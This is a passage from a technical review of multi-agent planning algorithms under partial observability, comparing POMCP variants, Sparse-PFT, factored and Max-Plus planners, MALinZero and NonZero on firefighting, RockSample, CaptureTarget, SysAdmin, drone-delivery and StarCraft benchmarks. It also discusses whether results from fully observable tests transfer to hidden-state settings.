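Suppose five of ten particles have the tiger on the left and five have it on the right. Both agents listen, and the first step of the procedure produces two reports of "left". The new weights give a probability of 0.9698 that the tiger is on the left. If the agents then open the right door together, the simulated reward is 17.9. A POMCP simulation would return either 20 or −50 for the same joint action, so the search would need many simulations to estimate the average.

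### Why the tree no longer branches on joint observations

Sparse-PFT limits each joint action at a node to $C$ successors. The first $C$ times the search tries that action, it simulates a new particle set and finishes with a rollout. After that, it picks one of the $C$ stored sets at random and continues the search from it.

With ten firefighters, a POMCP node may need 1,024 branches after a joint action. Sparse-PFT with $C=10$ has at most ten, and the limit would be the same for 64 agents. The simulator samples joint observations with the right probabilities, so averaging over the stored sets gives a fair but rough estimate of the future value.

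The planner tracks the team's real belief with a larger weighted particle filter outside the tree. Each simulation starts by drawing $C$ fresh particles from that filter, so the whole search uses many more than $C$ particles.

A small $C$ can nevertheless mislead the search. If $C$ were 1, every node below the root would contain a single state, and the search would choose joint actions there as if the team could see that state, which is the mistake QMDP makes. With many agents, ten particles can have nearly the same effect. In the simplified firefighting problem with 64 independent houses, the particle that produces the simulated reports matches about 54 of them, and the best of the other nine matches about 38. Each extra match multiplies a particle's weight by 5.7, so the first particle gets practically all the weight. The simulated team then acts as if it knew the condition of every house,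 although real reports would leave each house 15% uncertain.

### What the guarantees cover

Lim and colleagues proved that the optimal action values of the particle-belief model are close to those of the original problem with probability at least

$$1-O\big(C^D e^{-tC}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the planning depth, and $t$ depends on the rewards, the probabilities, the number of particles and the accuracy required. The proof uses an intermediate algorithm, Sparse Sampling-$\omega$, which is too slow to be practical. The algorithm's estimates are close to the optimal values of both models, so those values must be close to each other. A second theorem covers an agent that replans after every real observation.

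The result holds for any MDP algorithm, not just UCT. Any guarantee the algorithm has on the particle-belief model carries over to the hidden-state problem, with an added error from approximating the belief with particles. Because an MPOMDP reduces to a single-agent POMDP, the guarantee also carries over to team planning that estimates a value for each joint action as a whole.

The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states or observations. Galesloot and colleagues list its other conditions: a finite horizon, finitely many actions, bounded rewards, and a limit on the ratio of an observation sequence's probability given the true states to its average probability. A larger ratio weakens the bound, and the ratio can grow with the size of the team. After one step of the tiger problem from an even belief, it is at most 2, however many agents listen. In the houses problem with $n$ agents,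 it can reach $1.7^n$, which is about 200 for ten agents and $6\times10^{14}$ for 64.

The guarantee also requires a large number of particles, $C$. With ten particles and a depth of ten, $C^D$ is ten billion, so even ignoring the hidden constants, the bound is vacuous unless $t$ is above 2.3. The planners in the experiments below used ten particles, and the theorem gives little reason to expect that to be enough.

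### The factored variants

Sparse-PFT removes the dependence on joint observations but not on joint actions. UCB1 still has to try every joint action at every node, and the search continues below a joint action only after trying it $C$ times. Four firefighters with two actions each have 16 joint actions, so with $C=10$ the search can fill the first level of the tree in 160 simulations. Sixteen firefighters have 65,536 joint actions, so filling the same level would take 655,360 simulations.

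Galesloot and colleagues combined Sparse-PFT with the two factored methods of FV-POMCP. FS-PFT, which uses factored statistics, keeps one tree of particle sets and stores an average return for each local action. This lets it compare joint actions it has never tried. But each joint action still has its own branch, so with a large team the search rarely repeats a joint action often enough to go deeper.

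FT-PFT grows a tree for each edge of the coordination graph. The trees share the same simulated particle sets, but each keeps its own counts and averages for its pair's local actions. With two actions per agent, a pair has only four local actions, so 40 evenly spread simulations can fill the first level of every tree, whatever the size of the team. Reusing particle sets adds an error, because the rest of the team may have taken different actions when the simulator produced a stored set than they take in the simulation that continues from it.

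The guarantee for Sparse-PFT doesn't extend to either variant. FS-PFT has the bias from adding up overlapping averages. Galesloot and colleagues have no convergence result for FT-PFT, and its per-edge filters give it a biased belief at the root as well.

### Nine planners on three problems

Galesloot and colleagues tested nine planners, each combining one of three ways of simulating with one of three ways of valuing joint actions. FS-POMCP and FT-POMCP are the two variants of FV-POMCP, and a W in a planner's name means that it uses a weighted filter.

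| Filter and simulation | Joint actions valued whole | Factored statistics | Factored trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted filter, one state per simulation | POMCP | FS-POMCP | FT-POMCP |
| Weighted filter, one state per simulation | W-POMCP | FS-W-POMCP | FT-W-POMCP |
| Weighted filter, one particle set per simulation | Sparse-PFT | FS-PFT | FT-PFT |

The first test problem was firefighting in a line, with two actions per agent. The second was a multi-agent version of RockSample on a 15 by 15 grid with 15 rocks. The robots start on the west side, and the team earns 10 for each valuable rock, loses 10 for each worthless one, and earns 10 when a robot leaves on the east side. The third was CaptureTarget, in which the agents chase a target on a 12 by 12 grid. The target always moves to the position furthest from them. An agent can see only along its own row or column, and its sensor often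 misses the target. The team earns 1 for a capture and nothing otherwise.

| | Firefighting | RockSample | CaptureTarget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions for $n$ agents | $2^n$ | $20^n$ | $4^n$ |
| Joint observations for $n$ agents | $2^n$ | $3^n$ | $2^n$ |
| Longest run, in steps | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Time limit per step | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Most simulations per step | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

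They wrote all nine planners in the same Python program and averaged each result over 100 episodes. Planners with one joint filter used the same total number of particles as planners with a filter for each edge.

In firefighting, the coordination graph follows from the problem, since only neighbours share a house. In the other two problems, any agents may need to coordinate, depending on where they are, so no fixed sparse graph is correct. Galesloot and colleagues still used one, joining odd numbers of agents in a line and splitting even numbers into separate pairs.

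### Firefighting with 64 agents

Earlier tests of such planners used at most ten firefighters and two RockSample robots. The factored planners ran with 64 firefighters and six robots. The three planners that assign a value to each joint action as a whole could not run with more than 20 firefighters or five robots on the large grid.

With four firefighters, the planners performed similarly, and all found good plans compared with SARSOP, an offline planner given 30 minutes to compute. Only the factored planners did well with many agents. FS-W-POMCP was the best of them, narrowly ahead of FT-POMCP at 64 agents.

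Without weights, a particle in one of FT-POMCP's per-edge filters has to match only two agents' observations, while a particle in FS-POMCP's single filter has to match all 64. This is probably why weighting helped FS-POMCP consistently and FT-POMCP only slightly.

FS-W-POMCP's first place is more surprising. It used a single joint filter with 1,260 particles for 64 agents, and in the simplified houses problem, one update would reduce such a filter to an effective sample size of one or two. The drop may be smaller in the full benchmark, but the result suggests that a good firefighting plan doesn't need an accurate belief.

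Galesloot (2024) varied the number of particles in a master's thesis on the same planners, *Scaling Online Planning for MPOMDPs with Many Agents*. With 16 firefighters, plain POMCP improved by only about 6%, within the margin of error, when its filter grew from 150 particles to 1,500. FT-POMCP did about as well with ten particles per edge as with 100. The POMCP result may mean only that both filters failed, because a rejection filter in the houses problem would keep one particle in 65,536. The FT-POMCP result is better evidence that this benchmark requires little accuracy in the belief.

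### RockSample, where small teams do better without factoring

Galesloot and colleagues plot their returns, but the thesis has tables from separate runs that used 20 particles per simulated set instead of 10. These are the thesis's average discounted rewards on the large grid with 15 seconds per step. The factored planners used variable elimination.

| Planner | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots | 6 robots |
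|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | out of resources |
| W-POMCP | 8.4 | −1.5 | 0.0 | out of resources |
| Sparse-PFT | −1.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | out of resources |
| FS-POMCP | 3.4 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −3.8 |
| FS-W-POMCP | −2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| FS-PFT | −5.8 | −5.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| FT-POMCP | −1.3 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 3.4 |
| FT-W-POMCP | 1.7 | 3.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| FT-PFT | −3.8 | −3.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

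W-POMCP was best with three robots, and a factored planner was best with four or more. On a 7 by 7 grid with eight rocks, where each robot has only 13 actions, the change came at a larger team size. With four robots, W-POMCP averaged 26.6 and the best factored planner averaged 7.9. With five robots the two were close, at 8.5 and 7.0. With six robots and 4.8 million joint actions, W-POMCP scored nothing and FS-W-POMCP scored 6.6. The published paper also reports that whole joint actions work better for small teams and factoring works better for large ones.

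The experiment shows that factored planners can run with six robots, but not that they plan well for them, because no planner's score on the large grid is good in absolute terms. A robot that ignores the rocks and walks straight east leaves after 15 moves, and its bonus of 10 is then worth about 4.9 after discounting. Three such robots would earn about 14.6 and six would earn about 29, far more than any planner in the table earned. Silver and Veness's single robot earned 15.32 on a grid of the same size. The rollouts may partly explain the low scores. During the search, the team loses 100 whenever a robot leaves on any side but the east, and robots that start on the west edge and move mostly at random soon do so.

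Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. On the 7 by 7 grid with three robots, W-POMCP averaged 24.6 with five seconds per step and 11.1 with fifteen. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±2, so chance differences between episodes can't explain why it did so much worse with more time.

Galesloot and colleagues also tested DESPOT, which plans with a small fixed set of random scenarios. On an 11 by 11 grid with three robots, it averaged 25.1, against 18.0 for POMCP and 15.9 for FS-PFT. The comparison favours DESPOT because it ran in C++ and the others ran in Python. With more robots on that grid, DESPOT ran out of time or memory. It expands every joint action at each new node, and they see no clear way to add a coordination graph to it.

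### CaptureTarget, where the two sets of results disagree

Six agents in CaptureTarget have only 4,096 joint actions, so the choice of action is less of an obstacle, and the unreliable sensors make the belief matter more. The thesis gives the percentage of episodes in which the team caught the target, with 15 seconds per step and variable elimination:

| Planner | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
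|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | 8 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| W-POMCP | 28 | 62 | 69 | 54 |
| FS-POMCP | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| FS-W-POMCP | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FT-POMCP | 26 | 36 | 33 | 51 |
| FT-W-POMCP | 15 | 41 | 20 | 55 |
| Sparse-PFT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the thesis, weighting greatly improved plain POMCP but did not consistently help the factored planners, and FS-W-POMCP hardly ever caught the target. In the published paper, both factored planners did better with weighted filters, and FS-W-POMCP beat W-POMCP except with four agents. The thesis allowed three times as long per step, so a lack of planning time can't explain why FS-W-POMCP did so much worse there. On this problem, the evidence that weighting helps is therefore stronger for plain POMCP than for the factored planners.

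The choice of graph mattered as much as the filter. When the agents worked in pairs, FT-POMCP with Max-Plus instead of variable elimination caught the target in 69% of episodes with four agents and 78% with six. With three or five agents in a line, it caught the target in only 18%.

All the planners that simulate particle sets did badly in both sets of runs. Galesloot and colleagues explain that a simulated step is already slow in CaptureTarget, and particle sets multiply the time it takes. The team also gets no reward until it catches the target, so the search has to look far ahead. These planners did better in firefighting and RockSample, but the POMCP variants generally outperformed them there too. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from a weighted filter at the root, and simulating weighted beliefs throughout the tree added little.

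### Graphs with many cycles

The coordination graphs in these tests have no cycles. *Scaling Cooperative Online Planning under Partial Observability for Many Agents* (Galesloot, 2023) handles denser graphs by removing edges before the planner chooses each joint action. The planner weights each edge by how much its two agents' choices can change the edge's value, then keeps the heaviest set of edges that connects the agents without a cycle. The loss in value is at most the sum of the removed edges' weights.

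The test problem was a network of computers, where each agent decides whether to reboot its machine and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. With 72 agents, the planners that used variable elimination ran out of memory unless they removed edges first. The problem is an MMDP, so this result is about choosing joint actions, not about beliefs.

### Returning to one particle at a time

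Tan and Xu's planner, PF-MCTQ, avoids the computation that particle sets require in a different way. It simulates single particles, as POMCP does, down to a fixed depth, then applies QMDP to the particles collected at each leaf. It then works backwards through the tree, choosing the best action at each node. It also learns the transition and observation probabilities as it acts, whereas Sparse-PFT needs them in advance.

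The bound on total loss is the sum of the errors from the learned model, the particle filter, the simulations and the use of QMDP at the leaves. For a fixed number of simulations, the bound first falls and then rises as the search gets deeper, because looking further ahead reduces QMDP's error but spreads the simulations over more nodes.

The analysis doesn't apply to UCB1, because UCB1 chooses actions using results from the current tree. Tan and Xu choose actions uniformly at random below the root. With ten firefighters and three actions each, each joint action would be tried, on average, in one of every 59,049 simulations that reach a node below the root, so a team version would still need some way to share results between joint actions.

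## Why team planners are tested with the state in view

When the state is hidden, a difference between two planners' scores can come from their beliefs rather than their search. In Galesloot's CaptureTarget runs with four agents, plain POMCP caught the target in 5% of episodes, while the same search with a weighted filter caught it in 62%. Plain POMCP's low score was therefore mostly due to its belief. FT-POMCP, which factors the joint actions, caught the target in 36% of episodes, but its lead over plain POMCP is not evidence against valuing each joint action as a whole.

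Researchers who want to study the search by itself can avoid this problem by letting every agent see the state, which turns the test into an MMDP.

### The argument

Choudhury and colleagues give this reason for testing their own planner on MMDPs. The planner extends FV-POMCP and could run on hidden states too. But the main difficulty for both planners is the number of joint actions, which is the same in an MMDP, so they left out the hidden state as an "extraneous confound". We can set out the reasoning as three premises:

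1. A team that can't see the state may score badly because its belief is inaccurate, because its search finds poor joint actions, or because it lacks information that no planner could have given it.
2. If every agent sees the state, there is no belief to get wrong and no information is missing.
3. Planners that see the same state differ only in how they search the joint actions.

It follows that a difference between their scores is a difference in search.

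Suppose a planner scores 30 over eight steps of the tiger problem. If the state is visible, the best possible total is 160, so poor search explains the whole shortfall of 130. If the state is hidden and the agents pool their observations, the best possible total is 47.72. No planner could then make up about 112 of the 130, and the other 18 could be due to the planner's belief about the state, its search or both.

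A hidden state can also make it hard to tell which of two planners searches better. With 64 firefighters, a single update can leave a joint particle filter with almost no useful particles. Both planners may do badly from such a belief, even if one searches far better.

### Other causes of a poor score

The argument omits some causes that remain when the state is shown. One is an incorrect model, since errors in the transition function still matter even though errors in the observation function no longer do. Suppose a drone's moves always succeed in the planner's simulator, but one in ten actually fails. A thorough search will send two drones closer together than is safe, while a poor search may keep them apart by luck and earn more reward. This can happen if the planner has learned its model, but not if it searches with the same simulator that runs the test.

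A poor rollout policy also does as much harm when the state is visible as when it is hidden. The simulated robots in RockSample that wandered off the west edge, for a penalty of 100 each, would have done so even if the planner had known which rocks were good. Choudhury and colleagues' pseudocode has no separate rollout policy. Each simulation uses the search's own rule to choose joint actions down to a fixed depth and ignores any rewards beyond it. This avoids the error from a bad rollout policy but introduces error from the short horizon. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a depth of 20, the ignored rewards carry about 12% of the total discount weight.

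Seeing the state can make part of the search harder, because the tree then branches on next states. If each of 32 machines has two equally likely next states, a joint action can lead to about four billion joint states. A search with 16,000 simulations would hardly ever reach the same joint state twice, so below the root it would have almost no earlier results to use. Such a test mainly measures how well a planner compares joint actions at the root.

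How much a team loses through missing information varies between problems, and a single measure of performance may not show the loss. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) reports on a simulated robot and a simulated human working together in the PARTNR benchmark, with the language model Llama 70B as planner. They succeeded in 76.9% of tasks both when they always knew where every object was and when they had to find the objects and could exchange what they knew only when they were together. But full information cut the number of simulation steps from 3,041 to 1,742.

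*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also finds little loss from partial observability for an agent working with partners it did not train with. Full observability improved the agent's score by only 7.2, which was not significant. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing more, because the agent also trained in a fully observable setting, while its test partners still saw only part of the state. Such partners may search or wait when they are unsure, and an agent that has not learned to expect this may lose some of what it gains by seeing more.

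The claim that only the search differs is safest when the planners share a simulator, a time limit and a way of valuing the end of a simulation. Even then, tests on an MMDP can't distinguish planners that differ only in how they handle observations. Galesloot and colleagues tested six planners that simulate one state at a time. If the state were visible, weighted and unweighted filters would give the same result. Factored trees would have no observation histories to split between groups, as Choudhury and colleagues point out for their own tests. That would leave only two distinct planners, one that values each joint action as a whole and one that uses factored statistics.

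### SysAdmin

Choudhury and colleagues first tested their planner on SysAdmin, a standard MMDP in which each agent looks after one machine in a computer network. Each machine is good, faulty or dead, and is also either idle, running a process or finished with one. The team earns a reward of 1 for each process that finishes. Processes take longer on a faulty machine, and a dead machine loses its process and makes its neighbours more likely to die. At each step, every agent decides whether to reboot its machine. Rebooting makes the machine good again but loses any process it is running.

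They connected the machines in a ring, a star, and a ring of smaller rings, and used these connections as the coordination graph. Their planner picks joint actions with Max-Plus, which passes messages between neighbouring agents. They compared it with the same kind of tree search using variable elimination, which finds the exact maximum. The other baselines were plain MCTS, independent Q-learning (in which each agent learns its own action values) and random actions. Each result is an average over 40 runs.

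With few agents, all the tree searches earned about the same and did better than Q-learning. With more than eight agents, plain MCTS ran out of memory on a computer with 128 gigabytes. If the search stores a count and an average for each joint action, at eight bytes each, it needs roughly 4 kilobytes per state with eight agents, a megabyte with 16, and 69 gigabytes with 32. With 16 agents, 16,000 simulations of 20 steps can visit up to 320,000 states. The Max-Plus planner needs only 192 averages per state for a ring of 32 agents, four for each edge and two for each agent.

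On the larger networks, the two factored planners earned similar rewards, except on the ring of rings, where Max-Plus did better. They differed more clearly in speed. For a ring of 32 agents, Max-Plus took about 16 seconds per decision and variable elimination about 35. Each decision involved up to 320,000 maximisations, so each maximisation and simulated step took roughly 50 and 110 microseconds respectively. The gap was much larger in Kok and Vlassis's results on dense random graphs, where elimination took thousands of times as long as Max-Plus. A ring is easy for elimination, which only has to compare about 256 combinations of actions for 32 agents.

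Because the state was fully observable, Choudhury and colleagues could also test details of the search whose effects would be hard to detect if the planner had only a noisy belief about the state. Their planner can keep a table of average returns for each agent, in addition to a table for each edge. It can also give exploration bonuses to single agents' actions, to pairs of actions, or to both. In rings and stars of four machines, it did best with single-agent tables and single-agent bonuses. Adding bonuses for pairs made little difference, and the other variants did much worse. Choudhury and colleagues used the best variant in all later comparisons.

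The Max-Plus and variable elimination planners therefore differ in more than how they find a maximum. The variable elimination planner has no single-agent tables and spreads its bonuses differently. Its rewards also fell sharply when the exploration constant was low, while those of the Max-Plus planner did not. The published pseudocode suggests that the Max-Plus planner updates each edge with only its own two agents' share of the return, while the variable elimination planner does not divide the return this way. However, a formula earlier in the paper divides the return for both, so the programs may not differ here. All of these are differences in search, as the argument requires, but they make it hard to credit the result to Max-Plus alone.

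### Multi-Drone Delivery

In SysAdmin each agent has two actions and the graph never changes. Choudhury and colleagues designed a second problem, Multi-Drone Delivery, to be harder, with more actions per agent and a changing graph. Drones start in random cells of a grid, and each has to reach one of four circular regions and board a vehicle there. Each drone has ten actions. It can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, stay where it is, or board. A drone receives a reward of 1,000 for boarding and a small reward for moving closer to its region. The team receives a penalty when drones come too close together, try to enter the same cell, or try to board in the same region at the same time.

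Two drones at opposite ends of the grid don't need to coordinate, but they may need to a few steps later, so the planner rebuilds the graph for each state. The graph joins any two drones that are close together, and all drones heading for the same region, since they have to take turns to board. On average, each drone has 2.4 neighbours in a team of eight and 11.8 in a team of 48.

| Drones | Joint actions | Simulations per decision | Noise setting |
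|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10^{8}$ | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| 16 | $10^{16}$ | 8,000 | 0.05 |
| 32 | $10^{32}$ | 16,000 | 0.05 |
| 48 | $10^{48}$ | 24,000 | 0.02 |

Over 20 runs for each size, the Max-Plus planner earned far more than the other methods and could still plan for 48 drones. Plain MCTS and variable elimination soon ran out of memory. With eight drones, variable elimination took about 40 seconds per decision and Max-Plus about one. Variable elimination also earned slightly less when it could run, which Choudhury and colleagues attribute to its fixed graph.

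The problem's design makes exact elimination infeasible for large teams. If 48 drones head for four regions, at least one region has 12 or more, and the graph joins all of these to each other. Eliminating the first of them would require a table with at least $10^{11}$ entries. Max-Plus needs about 29,000 averages per state for the whole team, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best joint action on a graph with so many cycles, and there is no exact planner for 48 drones to compare it with. The results show that Max-Plus can coordinate the drones well enough to deliver them, but not how far it is from optimal.

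The larger teams also have finer grids, less noise and more simulations, so we can compare planners within a row of the table but can't tell from it how performance falls as a team grows. The search looks only ten steps ahead at every team size, so a drone that starts further than that from its region never reaches the boarding reward in a simulation. Until it gets closer, only the small rewards for progress guide it.

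A hidden state would have made these results much harder to obtain. If the drones' moves were as unreliable as those of the grid robots described earlier, a particle in the correct state would have only about a 0.00007 probability of matching the next reports from all 48 drones. A joint particle filter would then have failed whether the planner used Max-Plus or variable elimination.

### MALinZero: one number for each agent's action

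More recent planners do without a coordination graph. MALinZero, the planner that Tang, Chen and Lan introduced, assumes that a joint action's return is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent. With eight agents and ten actions each, it has 80 numbers to learn instead of 100 million. It represents a joint action as a list $a$ of 80 zeros and ones, with a one for each agent's chosen action, and its search rule, LinUCT, prefers joint actions with a high value of

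$$\hat\theta^{\top}a+\beta\sqrt{a^{\top}V^{-1}a}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the list of estimated contributions, and the matrix $V$ records how often the search has tried each action and each pair of actions. The square root is large when there is little evidence about a combination, so it acts like the bonus in UCB1. $\beta$ scales this bonus, and in the tree search a learned policy scales it too. A new node gets 60% of its branches by sampling from learned preferences, and LinUCT then proposes further joint actions until the node is full.

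When MALinZero fits the contributions, it gives more weight to returns above its predictions than to returns below them, because underestimating a good joint action could stop the search from finding it. Tang and colleagues prove that if returns are sums of these contributions, the total loss from trying inferior joint actions depends on the number of contributions (80), not the number of joint actions (100 million).

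The assumption amounts to a coordination graph without edges, so it fails when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. For example, the two robots at a narrow doorway might earn the team 10 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −20 if both go. If the search tries all four joint actions equally often, each robot's average return is −5 for going and 5 for waiting. The sum of these averages is highest if both wait, which earns nothing.

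### NonZero: changing one or two agents at a time

*NonZero* addresses this weakness. Its planner keeps a short list of candidate joint actions at each node and extends the list by changing the action of one agent or two. With eight agents and ten actions each, a candidate has 72 one-agent changes and 2,268 two-agent changes, which is far fewer than 100 million. For a pair of changes $u$ and $v$ to the joint action $a$, the planner computes an interaction score from predicted returns $\eta$:

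$$\Delta^2_{u,v}=\eta(a^{(u,v)})-\eta(a^{(u)})-\eta(a^{(v)})+\eta(a)$$

Suppose two robots are at the large can, which neither can lift alone. The team earns 0 if neither lifts, −1 if only one does, and 10 if both do. Neither robot can improve on 0 by lifting alone, but the interaction score is $10+1+1+0=12$, so lifting together is worth trying. *NonZero* includes a proof that the search approaches a joint action that no change by one or two agents would improve by much. A team could still get stuck if three agents had to change their actions at once, as with a beam that takes three to lift.

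The formula for $\eta$ may not be able to represent the robots' problem. It adds up a score for each agent and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine to the total. This function always rises, so it doesn't change how joint actions rank. If each agent's score depends only on its own action, as the description suggests, two agents' changes that each lower the prediction separately must also lower it when made together. The formula would therefore rank lifting together below not lifting at all. The planner trains $\eta$ on a neural network that can represent such interactions, but the simpler formula can't reproduce them.

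### Results on matrix games and StarCraft

Both planners were first tested on MatGame, where the agents choose actions at the same time and receive a shared reward from a table. There is no state at all, so the test isolates the choice of joint action even more completely than an MMDP. The two papers share two authors and report identical baseline scores, which makes it possible to combine their results. These are the scores for eight agents with ten actions each:

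| Method | Sum, 1,000 steps | Sum, 2,000 steps | Sum plus noise, 1,000 steps | Sum plus noise, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 612.7 | 679.4 | 558.7 | 648.2 |
| MAPPO | 617.1 | 681.8 | 561.4 | 657.1 |
| MAZero | 618.8 | 692.7 | 615.2 | 672.3 |
| MALinZero | 637.1 | 705.2 | 630.1 | 693.4 |
| NonZero | 641.3 | 712.4 | 637.2 | 697.1 |

QMIX and MAPPO learn policies without tree search, and MAZero is an earlier method that searches a tree using a learned model. *NonZero* reports an improvement of about 14% with eight agents, which matches its lead over QMIX in the third column. It leads MAZero, the strongest baseline, by 2.8% to 3.7%. It leads MALinZero by about 1% or less, while the reported spreads are mostly around ±16.

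The games are a narrow test. In the "linear" version, each action has a number and the reward is the sum of the numbers chosen, so each agent should pick its highest. The "non-linear" version adds random noise to these sums. The noise has no pattern linking particular agents' actions, so neither version has a coordination problem like the doorway or the large can. MatGame measures how quickly a planner learns an additive reward, which is what MALinZero assumes. It gives no evidence that NonZero can find coordinated changes that MALinZero would miss.

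The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against an enemy team, is a better test of coordination. With 100 simulations per decision and three random seeds per map, MALinZero won over 95% of battles on three maps and NonZero won over 96%. Both papers report that their planner reached MAZero's win rate with 50% to 70% fewer training steps. In SMACv2, where the units and starting positions vary between battles, MALinZero roughly doubled the baselines' win rates on three maps, and NonZero nearly doubled the best baseline's win rate on at least two of them.

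### What these searches can see

Both papers define the task as a Dec-POMDP, in which each agent acts on its own history, but the search is not restricted in this way. Both describe a network that turns each agent's last four local observations into a list of numbers. A second network combines the lists and actions of all the agents, and the networks that predict rewards and values use the result. So the search has the whole team's recent observations but not the true state. Of the models in this report, this is closest to an MPOMDP, with a short window of the joint history in place of a belief.

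The window leaves out any evidence more than four steps old. The learned model returns a single prediction for each joint action instead of branching on what the agents might observe. In the tiger problem, such a search could not follow "both hear left" and "both hear right" down separate branches, so the value of listening would have to come from the value network.

The StarCraft scores therefore don't isolate the search by removing the hidden state. The comparison with MAZero comes close to isolating it in another way, because MAZero has the same four observations per agent, the same number of simulations and a similar set of networks. If missing information hurts all three planners equally, the differences between them should come from the search. But each planner also learns its model from the battles it plays. A better search wins more battles and so collects better training data, which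 may leave it with a better model too. By the end of training, the win rate reflects both. (NonZero has an additional network as well, which sets the starting values for its formula.)

Hidden information may also matter little on the original SMAC maps. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) cites Ellis and colleagues, who found that many of these maps can be solved without using the agents' observations and designed SMACv2 for that reason.

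### STAT: the same information for every method

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) makes its benchmark fully observable for a different reason. It compares learning methods, not tree searches. Some of these methods train or act with information from the whole team and others with one agent's view, so if the state were hidden, some would have more information than others. In the paper's Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), every agent sees the distances between agents and tasks, what each agent is doing, and which tasks are still available.

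Agents in STAT choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and stay for a fixed time to complete them. The designers also left out collisions, route planning and differences between agents, so that the main difficulty is dividing up the tasks. If two agents choose the same task at once, the nearer one gets it and the other loses a step, which is the same coordination problem as with the doorway robots. With five free agents and 12 open tasks, the team has 248,832 possible joint choices.

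Even with the state in view, two methods with nearly equal average returns may not coordinate equally well. Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine methods on each of nine versions of the problem, with three to nine agents, six to 100 tasks and five random seeds. Comparing the methods in pairs on each version gave 276 comparisons, and in 121 of them the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of these 121 pairs, one method's agents chose the same task as each other at least twice as often as the other method's agents did. In 38 of the 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many steps to these clashes.

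The reward function partly explains this. Completing the first task early on earns about 33, while an agent that loses a step is penalized only 1 and delays its next task slightly. Cardei and colleagues also retrained three methods with an extra penalty for each agent that lost a task to another. Conflicts fell by 3.8% to 22.4%, depending on the method, but the return from the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4% for all three.

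## Whether results with full observability carry over to hidden states

Choudhury and colleagues' Max-Plus planner could direct 48 drones when given their exact positions. Whether it would still outperform other planners if the positions were uncertain depends on which parts of the search rely on the state.

### What should carry over

At each node, a planner with a coordination graph must find the joint action with the highest total across a set of small tables. Variable elimination and Max-Plus do this without using the state, so for a given graph they need the same time and memory whether the node stands for a state or a joint history. Plain MCTS stores an average for every joint action in either case, so if these averages don't fit in memory in an MMDP, they won't fit when the state is hidden either.

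However, the number of simulations needed to fill the tables can differ greatly when the state is hidden. Suppose two agents in the tiger problem think the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and both open the same door. The reward is 20 or −50 depending on the particle, with a standard deviation of 35. The search therefore needs about 1,225 tries to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 1, whereas one try is enough when the state is visible.

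The graph may also depend on the state, as it does in the drone problem. At a node for a joint history, two drones may be close in some particles and far apart in others, so no single graph is correct for every particle. The planner could join every pair that is close in at least one particle, but that graph would be denser and harder to maximise over.

Fully observed tests also leave out other parts of the search. A team that sees the state has no reason to gather information, and its planner can't run out of particles and can share results between all routes to the same state. Gathering information pays off only in later steps, so these tests can favour a planner that compares many joint actions at the root over one that looks further ahead.

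### Two planners that tie until the state is hidden

Even an assumption about how to value joint actions can be correct when the state is visible but wrong when it is hidden. An example is a simpler version of the tiger problem with two agents and two steps, in which the tiger never moves. Whatever its partner does, an agent adds 10 to the team's reward by opening the treasure door, and subtracts 10 by opening the tiger's door or 8 by listening. The agents learn exactly where the tiger is if both listen, but nothing if only one does. As before, they don't see the rewards.

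The first planner estimates a value for each of the nine joint actions. The second keeps an average return for each action of each agent and adds the averages, which is a simple form of the assumption behind MALinZero. Both try all nine joint actions equally often, with no limit on the number of simulations.

With the state visible, the agents' contributions really do add up, so both planners open the treasure door with both agents in both steps and earn 40. When the state is hidden, opening a door at an even belief is worth 0 on average, and the last step is worth 20 if the team knows where the tiger is. The choice in the first step then has these values:

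| First joint action | Expected total over two steps |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −16 + 20 = 4 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | −8 |
| Both open a door | 0 |

The first planner listens with both agents and earns 4. For the second planner, the average return is $(4-8-8)/3=-4$ for an agent that listens and $(-8+0+0)/3\approx-2.7$ for an agent that opens a particular door, so it opens doors in both steps and earns 0 on average. More simulations don't help, because if the search starts to favour opening doors, the partner is less likely to listen and the average return from listening falls further. The second planner would choose to listen only if each agent listened in more than 40% of the simulations.

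The rewards in this problem are a sum over agents, but the information doesn't separate by agent in the same way. In a coordination graph, the two agents need an edge between them only when they can't see the state. A test with full observability would therefore have shown no loss from using the planner that needs less computation.

Two planners that search in the same way can also behave differently because they store their beliefs differently. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) gives an example with two cells, each occupied with probability one half. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied; under the other, both can be. An action that earns a reward only if both are occupied has an expected reward of zero under the first belief and a positive one under the second. A planner that stores one probability per cell can't distinguish these beliefs, and may simulate states that the true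 belief rules out. When the state is fully observable, each probability is 0 or 1, so storing them separately loses no information.

### Hidden states that hardly matter

It may be possible to do well on a benchmark with a hidden state without using observations or memory, so a hidden state does not by itself make a benchmark a better test. The best-known case is the original StarCraft challenge, SMAC. In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis and colleagues tested policies that see only the number of the current time step. These policies still won a non-trivial share of battles on many maps, because the battles vary too little to require reacting to what happens. The SMACv2 benchmark generates new battles, so a memorised sequence of actions no longer works as well.

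*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* looks for the same weakness in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. It trains policies with two standard learning algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, using ten random seeds for each. It then computes six diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What it measures |
|---|---|
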